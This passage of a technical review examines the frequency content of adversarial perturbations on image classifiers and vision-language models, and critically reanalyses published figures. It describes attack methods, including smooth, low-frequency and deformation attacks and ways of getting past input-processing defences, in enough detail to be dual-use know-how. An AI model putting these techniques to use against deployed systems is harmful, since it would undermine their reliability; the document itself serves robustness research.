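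SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, also has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Bernhard and colleagues found that SVHN images and the useful information in them are concentrated at low frequencies, whereas in CIFAR-10 both are spread across the spectrum. An ordinary SVHN network was sensitive to low-frequency noise but not to noise at the highest frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both.

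They then trained networks to give nearly the same output for an image and for its low-frequency copy, by minimising

L(x, y) + λ ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖₂²

where f gives the network's raw class scores. With the best filter setting, the SVHN network kept 41% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images of 224 by 224 pixels, no setting gave any robustness. If CIFAR-10 perturbations worked only through fine detail, we might expect this constraint to help there too. But the constraint applies to clean images, so the network may ignore their ordinary fine detail and still respond to the unusual detail that an attack adds.

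Bernhard and colleagues also made adversarial examples on networks given only the high frequencies of images. The stricter the filter, the less often these examples fooled an ordinary network. They infer that efficient perturbations need a wide range of frequencies. This is weaker evidence, because a perturbation can also fail to transfer when the two networks have learned different patterns.

### A wavelet study and its band labels

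Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) seem to have reached a third answer in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*. They used wavelet packets to split each image into a low-frequency band (a) and a high-frequency band (d), then split every band twice more, giving eight bands. In each band they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images, where 1 means no change apart from scale. They attacked four networks with FGSM and PGD, using 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

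The band they label daa had the lowest similarity, averaging 0.647. They read this label as the upper part of a low-frequency band, and concluded that perturbations are mainly in "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands". In their conclusion section, however, they place most perturbations in the lower part of the high-frequency bands.

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest a simpler reading, in which the letters in a band's name run from the first split to the last, as they do in common wavelet software. If a perturbation is unrelated to the image, the ratio of its power to the image's power in a band is about 1/c² − 1, where c is the similarity. The ratio for a whole band must fall between the ratios for its two parts. The high band, d, has a ratio of 0.63. Zhang and colleagues assign it the parts ad and dd, whose ratios of 0.16 and 0.48 are both too low. The parts da and dd fit,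 with ratios of 1.19 and 0.48, so daa seems to be part of the high band.

After each split, the method also keeps only every second sample, which reverses the order of the frequencies within a high band. When we account for this too, daa has the highest frequencies of the eight bands. The table lists the bands in order of frequency. Its last column gives the ratio we would expect for a flat perturbation added to images whose power falls as one over frequency squared. We calculated this ratio using the middle frequency of each band and a single scaling constant fitted to the seven upper bands.

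| Band, coarse to fine | Similarity | Perturbation power ÷ image power | Expected for a flat perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| aad | 0.971 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| add | 0.939 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ada | 0.899 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| dda | 0.851 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| ddd | 0.770 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| dad | 0.692 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| daa | 0.647 | 1.39 | 1.28 |

The fit is close for every band except the coarsest, which has far more power than the law predicts because it also contains the image's average brightness. This rough calculation uses averages over 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, so it can't rule out differences between them. Even so, the results look like the flat spectrum of Yin and colleagues, measured relative to the image.

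Zhang and colleagues also built a black-box attack that searches for perturbations within chosen frequency bands. On CIFAR-10, searching only the coarsest band fooled a ResNet-50 on 95.5% of images, more than searching either of the two finest bands alone. So when limited to one band, this attack did not work best in the bands that FGSM and PGD disturb most relative to the image.

### Why adversarial training lowers the frequencies

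Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for their adversarially trained network had a spectrum similar to that of natural images. Huang and colleagues saw the same shift towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, provide the first step of an explanation. For a small budget, the highest loss that an attacker can cause is approximately

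L(x) + ε ‖∇ₓL(x)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where p is the norm of the attack. For an ℓ∞ attack q is 1, so the second term is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients. The penalty makes the network's output change more gradually as the image changes. It does not smooth the images.

The linear classifier from the previous section, whose best weight at frequency f was proportional to d(f)/P(f) (class difference over variation within a class), shows why such a penalty would favour low frequencies. With a squared penalty of strength λ on the weights, the best weight becomes

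w(f) ∝ d(f) / (P(f) + λ)

If P falls from 1 at the coarsest frequency to 0.001 at the finest, and λ is 0.01, the penalty reduces the coarsest weight by 1% and the finest by 91%. Fine detail varies so little in natural images that a classifier needs large weights to use it, and the penalty discourages large weights. An ℓ2 perturbation becomes smoother along with the weights. Real networks are not linear and the penalty in the approximation is not squared, so this explains the direction of the change but not its size.

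The formula also suggests that adversarial training will change little when the classes hardly differ in fine detail, because d(f) is then small at high frequencies and the weights are already concentrated at low ones. This would fit what Maiya and colleagues found on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, where the gradients were at low to middle frequencies before adversarial training, which only concentrated them further. They object to the common claim that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, because it holds for CIFAR-10 but not for the other two datasets.

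Networks trained this way make better use of coarse information. When Huang and colleagues kept only the central 8-by-8 block of low frequencies in each CIFAR-10 image, an adversarially trained network still labelled 57.8% correctly, while an ordinary one labelled 17.9% correctly. On complete images, the ordinary network was better, at 94.4% against 82.0%.

The change is often visible. Helland and VanHoudnos altered a picture of a bird so that networks would label it "ship". As they allowed larger perturbations, the perturbation against an adversarially trained network began to look like a ship, while the picture made against an ordinary network still looked like a bird with added noise. They show this with example images and don't measure the frequencies involved.

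Perturbations against adversarially trained networks can still be rougher than photographs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared the amplitudes of 1,000 clean images with those of their attacked versions. The relative differences were mainly at middle to high frequencies for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. If the perturbations had the same spectrum as natural images, the relative differences should have been about even across frequencies. A perturbation whose power falls with frequency, but less steeply than a photograph's, would fit both this result and the shift that Yin and colleagues saw.

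### Transformers

Ortega Caro and colleagues had already found that perturbations were lower in frequency for three small vision transformers than for a ResNet18. Chen and colleagues attacked larger transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) and several convolutional networks with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, using images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They filtered the attacked images to keep only frequencies below a cutoff, then raised the cutoff step by step.

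As the cutoff rose and finer detail returned, convolutional networks' accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images first rose to about 40%, then fell to zero. At low cutoffs, these networks did about equally well on clean and attacked images, while transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harmful part of a perturbation is at middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and at low and middle frequencies for transformers.

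For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found the low-frequency part of the perturbation more harmful. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues filtered only the perturbation, while Chen and colleagues filtered the whole attacked image. An ordinary convolutional network fails on most heavily blurred images even without an attack. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet18 was only 17.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 images that kept a quarter of the frequency range in each direction. When accuracy is already that low, the gap between clean and attacked images has to be small.

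The same problem could exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of network. If the transformers recognise blurred images better, low-frequency perturbations can lower their accuracy by more. Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding doesn't have this problem, because they measured the perturbations directly.

### Vision-language models

Models that combine images with text often use a vision transformer as their image encoder, but the measurements from 2026 differ from the low-frequency result. For four versions of CLIP, Nie and colleagues report that 89% to 95% of the energy in the loss gradient on ImageNet is at "mid-to-high" frequencies, which they interpret as a bias of the model.

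Whether this is a bias toward high frequencies depends on the cutoff, which the paper doesn't state for this measurement. Its default filter radius elsewhere is 40. In a 224-by-224 image, a circle of that radius around zero frequency contains 10.0% of all frequencies, so a gradient with its energy spread evenly over all frequencies would have 90.0% of it outside the circle. The gradients of the three CLIP versions that take images of this size had 89.0%, 89.3% and 90.2% of their energy above the cutoff. The fourth version takes 336-by-336 images, for which an even spread would give 95.5%, and its gradients had 94.8%. If the cutoff was 40, these gradients divide their energy between low and high frequencies almost exactly as random noise would.

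Nie and colleagues have stronger evidence from attacks limited to one frequency range. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did with 2/255. Part of this eightfold difference arises because there are fewer low frequencies. If "low" means a radius of up to 30, one of the ranges they mention, the low range includes only 5.6% of all frequencies. Even if CLIP were equally sensitive to every frequency, an attacker limited to that range would need an ℓ2 budget about four times as large. The comparison is inexact because they used ℓ∞ budgets, but it suggests that CLIP's greater sensitivity to fine detail explains only part of the difference.

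They also offer a proof that effective attacks must move towards high frequencies. The proof assumes that the perturbation is almost entirely high-frequency, so it isn't independent support for this claim.

The frequency range seems to matter less at larger budgets. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes PGD attacks on vision-language models with a budget of 8/255 and 400 samples. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum attacks were all highly effective. This is compatible with the results for CLIP, where the low-frequency disadvantage was clearest at budgets below 4/255, because success rates cannot show differences in efficiency when every attack succeeds.

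*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) shows that middle- and high-frequency changes can alter the captions these models generate. Its attacks change only those frequencies, so they don't show which frequencies an unrestricted attack would change most.

### Image size, norm, cutoff or normalisation?

The table lists what each study measured. An entry under "Result" refers to an ordinarily trained network unless it says otherwise.

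| Study | Data | Network | Attack | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (apparently) | Wide ResNet | PGD | Average amplitude of the perturbation | Even; lower after adversarial training |
| Bernhard and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | DIM, ℓ∞ | Amplitude of the perturbation | Fairly even; low if trained on low frequencies |
| Maiya and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, VGG-16 | PGD, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | Gradient of the top score | Towards high |
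| Maiya and colleagues | TinyImageNet, ImageNet | ResNet-18, VGG-16 | PGD, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | Gradient of the top score | Low to middle |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | PGD, ℓ∞ | Damage by each part of the perturbation | High part does more |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | PGD, ℓ∞ | Damage by each part of the perturbation | Low part does more |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Four convolutional networks | FGSM, PGD | Similarity of clean and attacked images | Largest relative change in the finest band, if the labels run from first split to last |
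| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Convolutional networks | Four attacks | Accuracy on filtered images | Middle and high parts do the harm |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Transformers | Four attacks | Accuracy on filtered images | Low and middle parts do the harm |
| Nie and colleagues | ImageNet | CLIP | None (gradient only) | Share of gradient energy | About 90% middle to high, close to even if the cutoff is 40 |

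Image size alone does not explain the contrast between datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ even though their images are the same size. Maiya and colleagues also tested the effect of size directly. They shrank the TinyImageNet and ImageNet images, trained new networks on them, and report similar behaviour. Shrinking should have some effect, because a pattern that repeats every four pixels repeats every two once the image is half as wide, but their equalised pictures can't show a moderate shift.

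The choice of norm doesn't seem to explain it either. Maiya and colleagues saw the same contrast with an ℓ2 attack. Chen and colleagues got similar results for three ℓ∞ attacks and for Carlini-Wagner, which they ran as an ℓ2 attack. All of these attacks rely at least partly on gradients, so we can't conclude much from them about attacks that don't use gradients.

The choice of cutoff can greatly change the reported percentage. If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly across all frequencies, its "high-frequency" share is 48% when counting the upper 31 of 64 equal bands, 75% when counting the top half of the frequency range, and 90% when counting everything beyond a radius of 40 in a 224 by 224 pixel image. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of all frequencies lies above the cutoff.

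Normalisation has a similar effect. Yin and colleagues measured the perturbation alone, whereas the wavelet study's similarity scores and Chen and colleagues' amplitude ratios are relative to the clean image. Relative measures make a perturbation with a flat spectrum look mostly high-frequency. They still suit a detector, which has to find the perturbation against the photograph's own detail.

The contrast between datasets remains after all this. In two separate studies, the same network design, attack and measure gave a higher-frequency result on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet, and one of them found the same contrast with CIFAR-100. The cause is less certain. The datasets differ in their subjects, their number of classes and how their creators prepared the images, and none of these studies varied these factors one at a time.

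## Can an added perturbation be smooth and still fool a classifier?

Yes, several attacks fool ordinary networks on nearly every image with smooth perturbations that contain almost no fine detail. However, a smooth perturbation usually has to be larger than a rough one, and the smallest perturbation that fools a given network may still be rough.

### The cost of smoothness for a linear classifier

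On a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of the weights w. Suppose an attacker filters the fine detail out of w and adds a multiple of the smoother pattern that remains. To reach the decision boundary, the new perturbation has to be longer than the smallest one by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the filtered and unfiltered weights. If the filter keeps some frequencies intact and removes the rest, this factor is

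1 / √s

where s is the share of the weights' energy that the filter keeps.

If the weights have equal energy at every frequency, keeping the lower half of the frequency range in each direction leaves a quarter of the energy, so the perturbation has to be twice as large. Keeping only the lowest eighth in each direction leaves 1/64 of the energy, so the perturbation has to be eight times as large. The increase is smaller if the weights already favour low frequencies, but there is always some increase unless the filter removes nothing.

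### Filtering the perturbation

SmoothFool applies this idea to deep networks. Dabouei and colleagues first run DeepFool to find a nearby adversarial image xₚ. They treat the decision boundary there as flat, and w as the direction perpendicular to it. They then blur w with a Gaussian filter g and scale the result so that it reaches the flat boundary:

r = [ wᵀ(xₚ − x) / wᵀ(g ∗ w) ] · (g ∗ w)

Real decision boundaries are curved, so one step may not change the label. If it doesn't, SmoothFool repeats the procedure from the new position. Some pixels may also leave the valid range of 0 to 1. Clipping each one separately would put sharp edges into the perturbation, so SmoothFool blurs these corrections too.

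They tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with nine networks in all. With a blur of standard deviation 2 pixels, the attack fooled every network on more than 99.9% of the images. On ImageNet, only 3.5% to 5.1% of the perturbations' energy was in detail fine enough for a one-pixel blur to remove, compared with 66% to 87% for DeepFool's.

Dabouei and colleagues write that these perturbations were only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's. This is about right for MNIST and ImageNet, where the ratios for individual networks range from 1.1 to 2.3. But on CIFAR-10 they list average ℓ2 sizes of 1.60 for SmoothFool and about 0.2 for DeepFool, a ratio of about eight. Their roughness scores imply a root-mean-square size of nearly 0.6 for DeepFool there, so a few very large perturbations, or an error in the table, may explain part of the gap.

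More smoothing makes the attack weaker. It still succeeded on every image with blurs of up to 4.1 pixels on MNIST, 8.4 on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 on ImageNet, but its success rate fell to 20% at 7.8, 124 and 165 pixels respectively. On CIFAR-10, a blur of 32.8 pixels, slightly more than the width of the image, still fooled the networks half the time. A blur that wide reduces the perturbation to little more than a uniform tint. The attack may fail at much smaller blurs on MNIST because the digits have no colour and a uniform change in brightness hardly affects their shape. The effect of very smooth perturbations also varies by class. At a blur of 100 pixels, one CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 52% of the birds but only 6.5% of the cars.

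Smooth perturbations got past defences more often. Dabouei and colleagues computed perturbations without taking the defences into account, then tested them on a defended ResNet-18. With a 5-pixel blur, SmoothFool succeeded 66% of the time against a network that removes noise from its input, compared with 11% for DeepFool. This comparison does not separate smoothness from size, because SmoothFool's perturbations are also larger. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so even a small disturbance can reverse the change.

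### Using only low frequencies

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), Guo, Frank and Weinberger keep only the lowest-frequency cosine waves of the perturbation and set the rest to zero. If they keep the lowest eighth of the frequency range in each direction, the finest remaining wave for a 224-by-224 photograph repeats every 16 pixels. The table shows their results when they restricted the Carlini-Wagner attack this way. The last column is the square root of their reported average squared error, converted to grey levels.

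| Frequency range kept, each direction | Values the attack can set | Success | Typical change (grey levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 3.2 |

The size stops growing in the last row probably because the average covers only the images that the attack managed to fool.

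Keeping the lowest eighth made the perturbation 1.6 times as large, far less than the factor of eight for a linear classifier with a flat spectrum. In the linear calculation, a factor of 1.6 means these few frequencies hold about 40% of the weights' energy. This fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that gradients on ImageNet are strongest at low to middle frequencies. The 40% figure is only a rough estimate, because the Carlini-Wagner attack does not always find the smallest perturbation.

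Guo and colleagues also added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Low-frequency noise, which is smoother, fooled a ResNet-50 more often than noise of the same ℓ2 size drawn from all frequencies. It fooled the model most often when they kept only about the lowest eighth of the frequencies.

This means black-box attacks need fewer queries, because many of them search by trying random changes. The boundary attack, for example, starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it step by step towards the original. With low-frequency noise, it needed a median of 1,128 queries to produce a close match, compared with 4,020 for ordinary noise. It also made progress against JPEG compression and against a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels, whereas with ordinary noise it made none. *Guessing Smart* (2018) modifies the same attack with Perlin noise, a smooth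 random pattern from computer graphics.

Low-frequency attacks have fewer values to search, but that does not fully explain why they work well. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, limited a gradient-based attack to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the low frequencies always worked best.

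The low-frequency attack was more effective than an unrestricted one against some networks but not others. The unrestricted attack did better against NASNet, an ordinarily trained network. Against an adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack was more effective when both attacks took one step, but it had no advantage when they took ten. It was far more effective against the four best defences from a 2017 competition, all of which process the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences relied on perturbations being high-frequency.

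On CIFAR-10, restricting perturbations to low frequencies only weakened attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies in each direction to 46.4% with the lowest 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4. These rates appear to include the 12.9% of images that the network mislabels without any attack, so the real decline is steeper.

### Following the smoothness of the image

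A low-frequency pattern can still look out of place, for example as a broad ripple across a clear sky. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues make the perturbation smooth only where the photograph is smooth. They link each pixel to its neighbours, with a weight wᵢⱼ that is large if the two pixels have similar colours and close to zero across an edge. Given any perturbation z, they look for the r that minimises

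(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²

where r̂ is r after dividing each pixel's value by the square root of its total link weight. The first term penalises differences between strongly linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. As α approaches 1, the smoothing gets stronger. The result varies slowly across the sky but can jump at the edge of a roof and remain noisy in a tree.

They built this smoothing into an ℓ2 version of PGD and into the Carlini-Wagner attack, then tested both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

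| Attack | InceptionV3: success | ℓ2 size | ResNetV2: success | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.63 |
| PGD, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 | 93% | 4.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 4.91 | 99% | 9.84 |
| Carlini-Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 | 98% | 5.99 |

Smoothing made PGD weaker and its perturbations larger, as expected. It also made the Carlini-Wagner perturbations about 39% smaller, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. An extra constraint cannot lower the true minimum, so the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack must have found perturbations well above the minimum size. Ordinary PGD found smaller perturbations than either version of Carlini-Wagner, which confirms this. The smoothing also never removes a jagged pattern completely, so the attack could in principle still produce any perturbation by making z large enough. Smoothing therefore seems to have helped by guiding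 the search, and the result does not show that smooth perturbations can fool a classifier at a smaller size than rough ones.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a roughness score. Instead, they show that the smoothed Carlini-Wagner image looks much like the original, even under the magnifier described in the first section. Since an attack raises TV most in flat areas, a perturbation that is smooth there should avoid much of the increase. The perturbation as a whole can still be rough, so this attack challenges the idea that attacked images are rougher than their originals more than it challenges the idea that perturbations are rough.

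The method works less well on images that are mostly flat. On MNIST, which has solid black backgrounds, smoothing nearly doubled the size of PGD's perturbations, from 1.71 to 3.36. Perturbations smoothed this way also don't reliably defeat defences. On an adversarially trained InceptionV3, the smoothed Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 75% of images, compared with 95% for the ordinary attack.

### Minimising total variation

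Pooladian and colleagues search for the adversarial perturbation with the lowest TV. Like the boundary attack, their attack starts from a mislabelled image and moves towards the original. It alternates between a step that keeps the label wrong and a step that removes variation from the perturbation, much as TV denoising does for a photograph. A penalty that grows without limit near the decision boundary keeps the image from crossing back. The final image is therefore always adversarial, and the attack's success depends on how low it can make the perturbation's TV.

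The median TV was 2.52 on MNIST, 1.36 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNeXt network, and 13.4 on ImageNet with a ResNet50. The ImageNet attack succeeded only if the correct label dropped out of the network's top five predictions. For comparison, randomly moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by one grey level gives a TV of about 23, and doing the same to a 224-by-224 photograph gives nearly 1,200.

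On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of these perturbations looked like a faint tint over the whole picture or a few regions. A uniform tint has a TV of zero however strong it is, and Pooladian and colleagues do not report the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the perturbations, so we can't tell how much larger they had to be to stay smooth. On MNIST, a low TV didn't always mean a smooth pattern. Some of the perturbations changed only a few pixels, which kept their TV low because few neighboring pixels differed, but an isolated pixel is as rough for its size as independent noise.

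### Can people see smooth perturbations?

Researchers disagree about whether people can see low-frequency perturbations, partly because they looked at perturbations of different sizes. Sharma and colleagues found them visible at a budget of 16/255, though a picture of a standing woman was still recognizable as one. Perturbations without the frequency restriction were not visible at the same budget. Maiya and colleagues dispute an earlier claim by Wang and colleagues that low-frequency perturbations cause visible changes. They report that people cannot see them on larger datasets such as ImageNet, where their standard budget was 4/255, a quarter of the one Sharma and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues also call their perturbations imperceptible, at typical changes of one to three grey levels. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) says that people can easily see the perturbations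 of both Guo and Sharma, even when the norm is small.

Sharma, Guo and Maiya and their colleagues all relied on example images instead of testing viewers, so none establishes a visibility threshold. Still, smooth patterns should be easier to see at the same budget, because people detect faint contrast best at a few cycles per degree of visual angle. On a screen with 40 pixels per degree, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels has 2.5 cycles per degree, close to that peak, while one that repeats every two pixels has 20 and needs much more contrast to be visible. Smoothness can therefore make an attack easier to notice both by requiring a larger perturbation and by making each grey level of change more visible.

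Dabouei and colleagues argue instead that smooth perturbations can be larger because people notice them less than noise, and that an attacker could pass them off as shadows. This may be true of the smoothest perturbations, because sensitivity to contrast falls again at very low frequencies and a viewer who has never seen the original has little reason to suspect a slight tint.

### Results from 2026

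Recent attacks mostly use smoothness to fool networks other than the one they were designed on. The image generator Stable Diffusion has an autoencoder that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters this code, and small changes to it mostly produce broad, low-frequency changes in the picture. The attack also blurs the change to the code every ten steps.

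With a target budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, smooth perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled that network every time. They also fooled a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 71.3% of the images, compared with 49.5% for the best of seven other attacks. On a VGG-16, however, an attack called P2FA reached 98.2% and the smooth attack 92.8%. This pattern fits Chen and colleagues' finding that perturbations at low and middle frequencies harm transformers most. Smoothness may not be the only cause, because Shaar and colleagues also optimise over random resizing and cropping, and they penalise changes beyond the budget rather than forbidding them.

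*IDATA* (2026) uses a similar method, changing only the low-frequency part of a diffusion model's internal representation. It reports that this is harder to see and fools other networks more often than changing the whole representation.

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) write in *Frame the adversary* that it remains unclear whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies at all. Instead of choosing between low and high frequencies, their attack represents the perturbation with Gabor patches, small waves that each cover one part of the image. It limits a weighted sum of the patches' squared strengths. They report higher success than existing pixel-based and frequency-based attacks, but they limit perturbation size using their own norm, so their perturbations may not be the same size as those of the other attacks.

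Smooth attacks also work on a vision-language model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports PGD tests on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model. The attack succeeded on 79.0% of samples when limited to low frequencies, 82.25% when limited to high frequencies and 81.25% without a limit. With only 400 samples, these differences could easily be chance. Random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or both. The low-frequency attack changed 95.5% of them, so the smooth perturbations had a much larger effect than random noise.

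## Can an attack fool a classifier by moving pixels or removing detail?

Moving pixels by less than one pixel's width fools ImageNet classifiers on about 99% of the photographs they would otherwise label correctly, and removing faint texture works about as often. Neither attack has to make the image rougher, and removing texture usually makes it smoother.

### Small deformations

A deformation gives each pixel the value found at a slightly different place in the original image:

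x^τ(u) = x(u + τ(u))

Here u is the pixel's position and τ(u) is its displacement. A constant τ shifts the whole picture, while a varying τ stretches, shrinks or bends parts of it. The point u + τ(u) usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates, estimating the value there from the surrounding pixels.

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, adapt DeepFool to search for small deformations. Let f be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that f is negative while the network is right. For a small τ,

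f(x^τ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵤ d(u) · τ(u), where d(u) = (∂f/∂x(u)) ∇x(u)

The first factor of d(u) is how strongly f responds to the value of pixel u, and the second is the slope of the image there. Many displacement fields would bring the right-hand side to zero, which is the approximate decision boundary. ADef uses the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

τ = −f(x) d / Σᵤ |d(u)|²

Because d includes the slope of the image, it is zero in flat areas and tends to be largest at edges. The attack blurs d twice with a Gaussian filter to get a smoother field, then rescales the result so that it still reaches the approximate boundary. It deforms the image and repeats these steps until the label changes, which took about four rounds on ImageNet.

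Using a filter with a standard deviation of one pixel, ADef fooled Inception-v3 on 98.94% of the ImageNet validation photographs that the network had labelled correctly. Alaifari and colleagues allowed displacements of up to 3 pixels, but the largest displacement in a photograph averaged 0.60 pixel. The largest change in any pixel's value averaged 0.20, or 52 grey levels, which is more than six times a budget of 8/255. A displacement of 0.6 pixel can change a value by 0.2 at an edge where neighbouring pixels differ by a third of the full range. Results on ResNet-101 were similar.

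Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, also move pixels, but their attack, stAdv, optimises the whole field at once. It minimises a penalty for giving the wrong target label plus a multiple of

Σₚ Σ(q next to p) √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

where Δuₚ and Δvₚ are the vertical and horizontal displacements of pixel p. This is the total variation of the displacement field, so the attack limits the roughness of τ and puts no direct limit on the roughness of the image. A uniform shift adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is. The attack fooled two CIFAR-10 networks on 98.8% and 99.6% of images.

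### Can people see the deformations?

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers photographs beside their attacked copies for two seconds. Asked which looked more realistic, the workers chose the attacked copy in 47.01% of 2,740 comparisons (± 1.96 percentage points). A rate of 50% would mean the two looked equally realistic, so the attack seems to have left only faint traces.

A second study, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021), gave viewers unlimited time to judge whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Viewers called stAdv images the same 50.51% of the time, compared with 87.01% for identical pairs. The study used only ten photographs, but it suggests that people notice many of these deformations when they have time to compare the two images.

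Aydin and colleagues also tested a less visible version of the attack, which splits each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and deforms only the colour channels. Viewers judged these images the same as the originals 77.53% of the time. After the researchers excluded the least colourful CIFAR-10 images, the attack fooled a ResNet50 on 98.1% of the rest. When they limited each displacement to less than a pixel in each direction, it still succeeded on 88.8%.

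A roughness score calculated from the brightness channel alone is the same before and after the attack, apart from rounding and any clipping of values that leave the valid range. The attack might make the colour channels rougher, since it does not require a smooth field, but Aydin and colleagues report no roughness scores for those channels.

### Rotations and shifts

An attack can deform an image using only three numbers, an angle and two distances. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 31 angles and five distances in each direction, and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

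Ten random tries per image lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 47.8%. Following the gradient of the loss lowered it only to 63.1%, because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and distances vary. The earlier explanations of roughness, such as grid patterns in the gradient and the effect of taking its sign, don't apply to this attack because it never adds the gradient to the image, and its most successful versions don't compute one.

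### What a deformation does to roughness

Neither Alaifari nor Xiao and their colleagues measured the roughness of images before and after an attack, but we can derive much of the effect. The simplest deformation is a shift by a whole number of pixels, v, with whatever leaves one side of the image re-entering on the other. In an image N pixels wide and tall, each Fourier coefficient X[k] becomes

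X′[k] = e^(2πi k·v/N) X[k]

The exponential has magnitude 1, so the shift doesn't change the Fourier amplitudes, the power spectrum, the spectral slope or the spectral entropy. The shift only reorders rows and columns, so the singular values also stay the same, as do TV and squared-gradient energy if they include the differences across opposite borders. Cosine strengths and Haar wavelet energy can change, because they depend on where the image lies relative to a fixed grid.

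An experiment by Engstrom and colleagues comes close to this case. They surrounded each image with black so that shifting it would not push anything out of view, and trained networks on these padded images. On ImageNet, shifts alone reduced accuracy from 73.60% to 28.03%. The largest shift was 24 pixels. If they tested five evenly spaced distances, these were −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24, all whole numbers, and nearly half of the photographs had a misclassified copy that was exactly as rough as the original.

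The difference between the two images is a separate matter. Its power at each frequency is

|X′[k] − X[k]|² = 4 sin²(πk·v/N) |X[k]|²

For a shift of one pixel, the sine term grows with frequency almost as fast as the power of a natural image falls. In a photograph 224 pixels wide that follows the power law, the image's power along the direction of the shift falls by a factor of about 12,500 from the coarsest wave to the finest. The power of the perturbation, which is the difference between the shifted and original images, falls by a factor of only 2.5, so its spectrum along that direction is nearly as flat as those of the PGD perturbations that Yin and colleagues measured. This shift would therefore fit the perturbation claim but contradict the paired claim.

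Deformations that stretch an image can change its TV, but only by a limited amount. If the image consists of flat regions, its TV is the length of each boundary times the jump in brightness across it, summed over all boundaries. A deformation changes only the lengths.

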